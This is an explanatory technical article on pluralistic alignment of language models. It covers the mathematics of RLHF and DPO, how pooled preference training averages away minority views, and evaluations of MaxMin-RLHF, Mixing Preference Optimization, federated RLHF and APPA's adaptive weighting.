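# Pluralistic reinforcement learning and multi-model collaboration for aligning language models to diverse values

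## How preference training averages people, and three ways to represent them instead

A large language model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and answer in ways people like. In this second phase, called post-training, human raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

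Standard RLHF fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons. This does little harm when the request is to fix a spreadsheet formula, since nearly everyone wants the same thing. But people also ask chatbots about euthanasia, religious schooling and how strictly to raise children, and clearer instructions to raters would not remove their disagreements on these topics. Pluralistic alignment research tries to represent such disagreement in the trained model. Its methods fall roughly into two families. Pluralistic reinforcement learning changes the reward so that one model can serve, state or reproduce many views. Multi-model collaboration divides the work among several reward models or language models. Both build on standard RLHF, so their design choices are hard to understand without it.

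### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of preference training that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives one comparison per pair of answers, so a ranking of nine gives 36. From these comparisons, a second network, the reward model, learned to score any answer with a single number. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to write answers that score highly. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

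Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state for a prompt x and two answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here r is the reward, and the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

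The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, already included such a penalty to hold the policy near its starting point. There are two reasons to want it, according to Rafailov and colleagues. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution:

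policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the old probability of each answer y by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. When β is small, the answer with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability.

Developers cannot compute this solution for a language model because it involves a sum over every possible answer, so they approximate it through training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), samples answers, compares each reward with the one a separate value network predicts, and raises the probability of answers that score higher than predicted. It also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive for any one update to change the policy too much.

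Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because the exact solution can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

Several systems in later sections use a third algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. It drops the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage, the quantity that decides how strongly training reinforces it, depends on its peers. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents,

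advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last one less so. Rewards of 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all the sampled answers leave out the same minority view, they all lose the same points. Subtracting the mean cancels that loss, so the advantages don't push the model towards including the view.

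### What the average hides

Imagine that 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1. A single reward model, fitted to all their choices together, arrives at

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Nobody in this population has a preference of 0.74, because the majority prefers A considerably more strongly and the minority firmly prefers the alternative. A population in which everyone mildly prefers A, choosing it 74% of the time, would produce the same overall choice rate and so the same reward gap. Once the comparisons are pooled without the raters' identities, the fit cannot distinguish a mild consensus from two opposed camps. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, arguing that training towards the average preference treats meaningful human variation as noise.

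The policy stage can then amplify the majority's preference. A fitted preference of 0.74 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.05. If A and B were the only two answers and the reference policy gave them equal probability, the exact solution would give A a probability of 74% at β = 1, about 89% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. So at β = 1 the policy happens to match the raters' overall choice rate, but at β = 0.1 it almost never gives the answer that a fifth of the raters prefer. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same Bradley-Terry model, only without training a separate reward model. The next section covers an impossibility theorem that extends the problem to any single reward.

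The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so much of the data could not show where contractors would have disagreed. The contractors were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and warn that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target, for instance where a text disproportionately affects a minority group.

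Some evidence does favour averaging. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training set with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for labellers inside it. But the new labellers came from the same vendors, and most of the prompts were everyday writing and question-answering tasks, so these results are mainly evidence that averaging works where people broadly agree.

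### Three kinds of pluralism

If a model should not speak for the average person, it is not obvious what it should do instead. Sorensen and colleagues give three answers, which most of the later literature has adopted. Take the question whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and suppose that 50% of people favour a full ban, 30% a ban with exemptions and 20% no ban. (The shares are invented. They come from a similar illustration in Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026.)

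Under Overton pluralism, one response sets out the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On the car ban, the model would describe all three positions in a single reply. The definition doesn't weight views by their share of support, so the 20% view belongs in the reply as much as the 50% view does. This can create false balance if the range of reasonable views is badly chosen, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could state how much support each view has.

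A steerable model answers faithfully from a particular viewpoint when asked to. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would reason from that priority and might well arrive at a ban with exemptions. A model that produces a caricature when someone names a political party has changed its answer, but not faithfully, because the answer doesn't represent the party's voters. Somebody must also decide which viewpoints a model may take on.

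A model with distributional pluralism gives each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it. If asked the question many times, it would favour a full ban in about half of its answers, exemptions in 30% and no ban in 20%. This is useful for simulating an opinion survey but odder in an assistant, where each user would get one opinion chosen at random. The model would also reproduce common but harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

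These aims can conflict. A perfectly Overton-pluralistic model gives the same three-part reply every time, so it never produces the 50/30/20 split. A perfectly distributional model can match that split while giving only one view per reply. A method's success at one of the three aims is therefore weak evidence about the others, and papers that call a model "more pluralistic" without specifying the kind of pluralism are hard to interpret.

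### Whose answers count

The shares in the example would probably differ among residents of the centre, commuters who drive into it and the country as a whole. The people whose judgements define success are called the reference population, and a claim to pluralism has no definite meaning until someone specifies that population.

Wu and Bodhwani show with a hypothetical case how badly an unspecified reference can mislead. Two groups of equal size answer a question with options A and B:

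| Share choosing A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model speaking for them | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The model matches the whole population's distribution exactly, but it gets each group's opinions backwards, misplacing 60 percentage points in each. The two errors cancel because a population's distribution is the weighted sum of its groups' distributions, and many different sets of groups add up to the same total.

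Checking smaller groups only partly solves the problem, because each division leaves fewer respondents per group. An estimate for one combination of age, gender and religion may rest on a handful of people, so a model that matches it closely may be matching sampling error. Current practice is far from this limit, though. Of the 70 works in the survey's corpus, only 29 specify both a kind of pluralism and an empirical human reference. The four of these that address Overton pluralism all use an aggregate population, so none of them can be used to check whether the "range of views" in a response includes those of a given country or minority.

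### Shared measures and datasets

Two measures recur in the cases below. Value coverage is the share of the views or values on a reference list that a response expresses. It is usually measured with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions are, such as those of a model's answers and a population's, and is 0 when they are identical.

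Each measure has a weakness. A response can raise its coverage by listing every position anyone might hold, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing coverage with validity, the share of the response's views that people actually support. The distance between two distributions can be small even when a minority's view is missing. If people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, the model has moved only a tenth of the probability, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Reported figures are also easy to misread, because some papers give the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance.

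ValuePrism links situations to the values, rights and duties that bear on them. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes it as a large-scale dataset for value pluralism. OpinionQA contains questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, with the respondents' answers. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and answers from multiple countries, and it can be used for quite different tests. For example, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses it to check whether a model steered to a country picks that country's most common answer. A model could pass this test even if it never represented the people in that country who gave other answers.

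### Does post-training narrow the range of answers?

Pre-training rewards a model for giving each continuation about as often as it occurs in the training text, so views that are common among internet users should come out often and rare ones rarely. The RLHF objective does not reward matching these frequencies. To test whether post-training moves models away from the spread of human views, Sorensen and colleagues compared models from the Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 families before and after it. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Even before post-training, both models were further from American respondents than Japanese respondents were, at 0.26. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell, though the researchers could not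 confirm that one of the two GPT-3 versions was post-trained from the other.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the divergence on GlobalOpinionQA rose after instruction tuning, from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma 3, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen3 and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama 3.1. Across seven datasets and these three models, the instruction-tuned version matched the target distribution worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. Instruction tuning also made the models less steerable. When they had to adapt to examples of, say, one person's opinions, it lowered accuracy significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, it helped more often than it hurt, so the models had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

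Further training does not have to cause this damage. *Spectrum Tuning* fine-tunes models on data with many valid answers per question. This reduced Gemma's divergence to 0.077, slightly lower than that of the model without further training. However, the resulting models were generally weaker than the instruction-tuned ones on standard capability tests.

Models can also lose diversity before preference training, when they learn to imitate example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a model family with public checkpoints from every stage of training, across 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt and measuring how much they differed in meaning. The "Think" version, which first learned to imitate reasoning from two teacher models, lost 62% of its diversity in that stage and only 4% in DPO. The "Instruct" version,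 with more varied training data, lost 38% in imitation and 23% in DPO. Both kept little more than a third of the original diversity. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%, but they were much less accurate. The pluralistic rewards in this report, if applied late in training, may therefore start from a policy that has already lost most of its diversity.

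Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss of variety is a change of form. They compared five answers each from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 to 434 contested yes-or-no questions. The chat model's answers overlapped more in wording, with a similarity score of 0.36 against 0.17, but were about eleven times as long. When GPT-4 sorted the answers by stance, most of the base model's said yes or no, while the chat model's presented both sides much more often. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, the base model's answers that contained something missing from the chat model's tended to be unhelpful. On this account, post-training removes unhelpful answers and combines the rest into one response, which reduces distributional pluralism but increases Overton pluralism.

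This is a good reply to anyone who infers lost viewpoints from similar samples. If every answer to the car-ban question lays out the same three positions, any measure that compares samples with each other will show a collapse in diversity. The steepest losses in the Olmo 3 study could be explained this way. The Think model lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations that the study uses to test for a range of perspectives, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot identify which perspectives went missing. The model's answers on PRISM still tended to contradict one another, which would be unexpected if they all gave the same two-sided summary, but the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected real plurality or incoherence.

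The reply is narrower than its title suggests. It does not apply to the survey results, because a model cannot answer a multiple-choice question with a balanced essay, and Lake and colleagues themselves accept that distributional pluralism declines. The reply also does not explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's results well. Its answers to the contested questions were more alike than Llama 2 Chat's but only a quarter as long, so greater length cannot explain their similarity.

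Karouzos and colleagues tried to work out how much of the narrowing came from removing mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured how much of it remained among correct answers alone. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, which suggests that training had mostly removed mistakes, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Each side of the dispute is therefore right on some tasks. This calculation needs an answer key, which contested moral and political questions do not have. On those questions, a reply that presents "both sides" may still omit a third, or describe a minority's position in terms its holders would reject. Testing for these failures requires the judgement of the people concerned. OvertonBench, a benchmark discussed later with the first system trained to do well on it, takes this approach.

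## A reward model for each group: MaxMin-RLHF and adaptive weighting

If a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons matches no particular rater's preferences, a developer can instead fit a separate model to each group of raters and decide afterwards how much each group should count. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) group raters by how they choose, fit a reward model to each group, and train the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. They motivate the method with a theorem about single-reward RLHF that they call an impossibility result, though the theorem supports less than that name suggests.

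### What a single reward costs a group

The theorem is about a group's alignment gap. Suppose RLHF trains one policy on group u's own reward and another on the pooled reward, and we score both with u's reward, less the usual KL penalty. The gap is how much lower the pooled policy scores. Chakraborty and colleagues put a floor under it:

gap(u) ≥ λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

- η is the group's share of the population giving feedback.
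- ε measures how unusual the group is. Pick another group j and take the distance between u's preferences and j's. Then subtract the largest distance between j and any group other than u. For a choice between two answers, the distance is the difference in the probability of choosing A. The theorem needs ε to be positive, so u must be the group furthest from j.
- β is the price of moving away from the reference policy.
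- D is an upper limit on the size of the feature vector, the list of numbers by which the reward model describes an answer. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from those vectors, and it is positive only if no feature is redundant.
- L is 1/c, where c is the lowest probability the policy gives to any answer.

The proof starts from the fact that fitting the pooled comparisons gives the weighted average of the groups' preferences. An unusual group's preferences differ from that average by at least ε(1 − η). Under the Bradley-Terry model, choice probabilities change at a bounded rate as the reward's parameters change, so different preferences imply different parameters. Different rewards then lead to different policies, and any departure from the group's own best policy leaves the group worse off.

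In the earlier averaging example, 80% of raters prefer A with probability 0.9 and 20% prefer it with probability 0.1. ε is 0.8 for both groups, while 1 − η is 0.8 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority. We can also compute the gap exactly in a case this small, because it equals β times the KL divergence of the pooled policy from the group's own best policy. With β at 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the gap is 1.16 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority.

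A group can lose nothing from pooling. If three equally large groups prefer A with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the pooled preference is 0.5, which matches the middle group's exactly. That group's ε is negative, so the theorem correctly sets no lower bound on how much it loses.

The proof also makes strong assumptions: the reward is linear in the features, the data are unlimited, and the pooled preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models, so the last assumption generally fails. The algebra also has a slip in its final step, which squares 4D but not ε(1 − η). The argument therefore supports a smaller floor, containing ε²(1 − η)².

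None of this changes the direction of the result, but the guaranteed loss is almost zero for a language model, which gives some long answers a probability far below one in a trillion and so makes L enormous. The theorem is best read as a proof that the gap isn't zero. It also doesn't favour any particular remedy. When two groups have different best policies, no single policy can match both, including the one that MaxMin-RLHF produces, and the theorem doesn't establish which group should lose out.

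### Sorting the raters and training for the worst off

Developers rarely know which group a rater belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer it with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a chosen number of reward models and alternates between two steps:

1. For each rater, compute how probable each reward model makes that rater's choices, and assign the rater to the model with the highest figure.
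2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.

The algorithm stops when the assignments stop changing. It needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no demographic data. It works much better with several comparisons per rater. If one model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4, a single comparison favours the first model by less than two to one, but ten favour it by about 270 to one.

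At each step of the policy stage, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest average, and makes a PPO update to increase that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. The aim is to maximise the worst-group reward, which is the lowest of these averages. Chakraborty and colleagues take this objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions.

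### The tests on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

The small test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. One group supplied 80% of the preference data and preferred positive sentiment, while the other supplied 20% and preferred brevity. A sentiment classifier and a length count, rather than human raters, decided which answer each group "preferred". With a single reward, GPT-2 learned to write very positive reviews without regard to length, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test for the method because the two preferences don't conflict.

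The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and preferences that do conflict. GPT-4 acted as the raters. In the first pair of groups, one group wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The second pair disagreed over whether answers should be concise or very informative, and the third over whether they should be friendly or unfriendly.

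Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on the pupil/PhD pair while varying the group sizes. At 1:1 it predicted the second group's choices with an accuracy of 0.704. As that group became a minority, accuracy fell to 0.488 at 2:1, 0.452 at 6:1 and 0.42 at 10:1. For the majority it stayed between 0.716 and 0.728. An accuracy below 0.5 is worse than chance, so even at 2:1 the reward model got slightly more than half of the minority's choices wrong.

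They then trained policies and had GPT-4 use each group's preference to compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives win rates as percentages, with the majority's preference first.

| Training | Pupil / PhD | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
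| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 policy by 10 to 15 points for the minority in all three pairs, with no visible loss for the majority. But the comparison changes the group ratio as well as the method, because the raters in the clustering set-up were evenly split between the two groups. The single reward trained at 1:1 is therefore a fairer baseline, and against it the advantage shrinks to between 1 and 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The clustering algorithm placed every rater correctly after four rounds, but a minority of one in eleven, which is the kind of case the method is meant to handle, would be harder to find than two equal halves.

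MaxMin-RLHF's friendly and unfriendly win rates are also odd because they add up to 113%. If the two standards are exact opposites, every win on one should be a loss on the other, and the total should be about 100%. Perhaps GPT-4's judgments partly reflected general quality, or perhaps the prompt included the group's preference and the policy adapted to it. Either way, the numbers are weak evidence that one set of answers can satisfy people who want opposite things.

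### Average or minimum

Suppose the population is again split 80/20 and a developer can choose among three policies. The numbers are invented, and we assume for now that they measure the same thing for everyone.

| Policy | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average per person | Average per group | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| (6, 5) | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5 |
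| (5.1, 5.1) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Averaging over people picks (10, 0), which gives the minority nothing. Max-min picks (5.1, 5.1), which, compared with (6, 5), takes 0.9 from each member of the majority to give each member of the minority 0.1. Many people would probably choose (6, 5), which neither rule picks.

Averaging over groups does choose (6, 5), because it gives the minority as much weight as the majority. "Average" can therefore mean an average over people or over groups, which matters when reading the later experiments. The weakness of the group average is that it depends on how the groups are drawn. If the majority is split into four groups of equal size with the same preferences, the group average becomes the per-person average and (10, 0) wins again. Max-min doesn't have this problem, because duplicating a group doesn't change the minimum.

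There are also rules between the two extremes. One family, which later work borrows from Park and colleagues (2024), computes

(1/α) × log(average of exp(α × reward))

As α approaches 0, this becomes the plain average, and as α goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. At α = −1, averaging over people, the three policies score about 1.6, 5.7 and 5.1, so (6, 5) ranks first. Someone still has to choose α, which the raters' comparisons cannot determine.

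### Do separately fitted rewards share a scale?

All of this assumed that a reward of 5 means the same for both groups, but fitted rewards don't guarantee that. In the Bradley-Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on the gaps between rewards, so if a group chooses A over B 90% of the time, rewards of 1.1 for A and −1.1 for B fit its choices exactly as well as 101.1 and 98.9.

This is a serious problem for max-min. In the two-answer example, if both groups' rewards are centred on zero, max-min gives A and B equal probability. Adding 100 to all of the majority's rewards makes the minority worst off under every policy, so training then serves only the minority, even though no rater's choices have changed. The added constant doesn't affect which policy maximizes the average reward, because it raises every policy's average by the same amount.

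Shirali and colleagues generalize this. They consider rules that combine the groups' rewards for an answer into one number, and require the ranking of answers to be the same for every set of rewards consistent with the preference data. Under mild conditions, only affine rules, which take a weighted sum and add a constant, meet this requirement. This excludes max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards. Among weighted sums, they regard the average over people as the natural choice, since any other weighting would count some people more than others and need justification.

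Average reward is therefore the right target under three fairly specific conditions. First, the developer needs one policy for everyone, either because it cannot tell users' types apart or because answers shouldn't vary by user, as with matters of truth or safety. Second, people's choices are the only evidence about rewards. Third, an answer's combined reward must depend only on the rewards for that answer.

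This is a strong objection to using max-min on raw fitted rewards, but it concerns measurement and doesn't show that protecting the worst-off group is a mistake. If a developer can set a meaningful zero for each group another way, the minimum is well defined again. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned rules for collective decisions, connect the result to the old divide between maximising total welfare and protecting minorities from harm. They list protecting minorities without turning into excessive personalisation as an open problem.

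The average also has a scale problem. Shirali and colleagues assume that the same formula converts reward gaps into choice probabilities for everyone, so a gap of 2.2 always means a 90% choice rate. A careful group that answers consistently therefore gets larger gaps than a hurried group that cares just as much, and the average gives the careful group more influence.

Nor does standard preference training deliver the average. Shirali and colleagues show that with mixed raters, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. In one of their examples, three equally common types judge summaries:

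| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Average reward puts short and long summaries ahead of medium ones, at 1.33 against 1. The Borda count puts medium first, by a sliver, because it registers how often people prefer something and mostly ignores how strongly. (Max-min would choose medium as well, but deliberately.)

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In another example, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues found the same behaviour in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda winner was only the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who lean to neither party. A different answer had the highest average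 reward, and a modest change in the sampled alternatives changed the Borda winner.

No method can recover the average from anonymous comparisons, but a second comparison from the same rater is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of rater gives feedback on every pair, a version of DPO can find the best policy exactly, but it has to discard all the pairs on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this kind can avoid discarding them, and conclude that developers must train individualised reward models to use the data efficiently. Their results undermine the "min" in MaxMin-RLHF but give a good reason for its separate reward models.

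### Mixing finished policies instead

A more practical complaint came from Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*. Training against several competing rewards is unstable, they argue, and fitting many reward models and then running reinforcement learning on them is expensive. Their alternative, Mixing Preference Optimization, starts from policies that have each already learned one preference, for instance through DPO, and combines them without further reinforcement learning:

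mixed policy(y | x) ∝ policy₁(y | x)^w₁ × policy₂(y | x)^w₂ × …

The weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, any policy with substantial weight can nearly rule out an answer by giving it a tiny probability.

To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly draws a prompt and samples 40 answers from the reference policy. It then shifts weight towards the policy that assigns the lowest probability to the current mixture's answers. This resembles the MaxMin-RLHF loop, except that each step adjusts a few weights instead of updating a whole language model.

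Wang and colleagues also deal with the arbitrary zero. They subtract β × log(average of exp(reward/β)) from each group's reward, taking the average over the reference policy's answers. The best score any group can reach is then zero, and its score under any other policy is minus its alignment gap. Max-min on these rewards therefore minimises the largest alignment gap, which the theorem in *MaxMin-RLHF* bounds from below. In the two-answer example, it gives A and B equal probability whatever constants are added to the rewards. Compared with the pooled reward, the minority's loss falls from 1.16 to 0.51 and the majority's rises from 0.10 to 0.51.

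This version of max-min also falls outside the proof that only affine rules are well defined, because the quantity it subtracts depends on the rewards of other answers, which the proof doesn't allow for. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count falls outside the proof for the same reason. This version still assumes that all groups choose with equal consistency.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B, aiming to make it helpful, harmless and humorous. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared its answers with the reference model's. With β at 0.5, MPO's lowest win rate across the three aims was 53.1%, against 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF and 50.0% for Reward Soups, which combines models each trained for one aim, with equal weights. With β at 0.1, the lowest win rates were, in the same order, 46.3%, 44.6% and 44.8%, so all three methods made the model less helpful than before.

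I would not conclude much from MaxMin-RLHF's worse result here. It had to rely on three off-the-shelf reward models, two of them based on GPT-2 Large, while MPO's component policies were trained directly on preference data. The aims are also qualities that most people want in an answer to some degree, not the views of groups who disagree. MPO avoids the joint training run only once a policy for each preference exists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MPO must keep several policies in memory and find new weights whenever someone adds a preference.

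### Groups that keep their data

MaxMin-RLHF needs everybody's comparisons in one place. Some groups may not want to hand theirs over, and federated learning is a way of training a shared model without collecting the data centrally. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a version for RLHF in which each group, such as a country, acts as a single participant:

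1. A central server holds the policy, generates answers to survey questions and sends them to all the groups.
2. Each group scores the answers locally with PluralLLM, a small model that predicts how the group's members would respond, given a few examples from the group's own data.
3. The groups return only their scores. The server combines them into one reward and makes a PPO update.

This protects individual records better than it protects a group's opinions, since a server that sees enough scores could work out roughly what the group thinks. The server must also still decide how to combine the scores. The 2025 evaluation used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys to compare the average, minimum and maximum with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with poor scores so far.

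The adaptive rule often tied with the plain average, probably because it switches to a plain average whenever a fairness index reaches 0.9. On two of the measures, the model already scored 0.97 and 0.98 on this index before reinforcement learning began. When the model ranked answers under the Borda reward, where the index started lower, adaptive weighting raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61, but the worst-off group scored slightly lower, at 0.45 against 0.47. Srewa and colleagues accept that this dataset may be relatively easy to align across groups.

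### APPA's adaptive weights

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, refined the rule and tested it more widely. The server keeps a running record h of how well the policy has served each group, starting at zero:

new h = 0.8 × old h + 0.2 × the group's average reward in this round

Before each update it turns the records into weights that sum to 1:

weight = exp((1 − h) / 0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

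The policy's reward for an answer is then

log(average over groups of exp(weight × the group's reward))

Since weights and rewards all lie between 0 and 1, this behaves much like a weighted average. If two groups have records of 0.8 and 0.6, the worse-served group gets 88% of the weight. If the records are 0.80 and 0.78, it gets 55%. So APPA acts almost like a minimum when groups are far apart and almost like an average when they are close, and no group's weight reaches zero. A group could gain influence by understating its satisfaction, which is a problem for any rule of this kind.

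The method still switches to a plain average, but at a fairness index threshold of 0.99. The index for a question is 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean, and the server averages the index over questions. An index of 0.99 corresponds to a standard deviation of about a tenth of the mean.

Srewa and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B on two datasets. GlobalQA has 2,554 Global Attitudes questions and groups people by country, while OpinionQA groups Americans by demographic. In one task the model predicts what share of people would choose each answer, and in the other it ranks the answers. The table shows worst-group scores on held-out questions, where 1 is a perfect match. "Before RL" refers to the models once they had been fine-tuned on the most common answer to each question.

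| Data and task | Model | Before RL | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, shares | Gemma | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| GlobalQA, ranking | Gemma | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, shares | Gemma | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
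| | Llama | 0.601 | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | Gemma | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

APPA's headline claim of up to 28% better worst-group alignment than averaging comes from Gemma's rankings on GlobalQA, where APPA scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. Gemma scored 0.434 before any fine-tuning, so APPA improved on the original model by about 6%. Fine-tuning on majority answers had lowered the score considerably, and averaging only partly reversed the drop. When the models stated shares, APPA's advantage over averaging was mostly 2 to 4%. The exception was a 15% advantage with Qwen on GlobalQA, but there averaging left the model worse than before reinforcement learning, which looks more like a failed training run than a general weakness of averaging.

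APPA falls behind the other rules mainly on OpinionQA. In the Llama and Qwen rankings, the minimum rule served the worst-off group better than APPA did. For Gemma and Qwen, no rule matched the score from before reinforcement learning. Averaging gave Gemma a higher overall ranking score than APPA, 0.518 against 0.503. When Qwen output shares on OpinionQA, the minimum rule reached an average score of 0.823 and APPA reached 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity.

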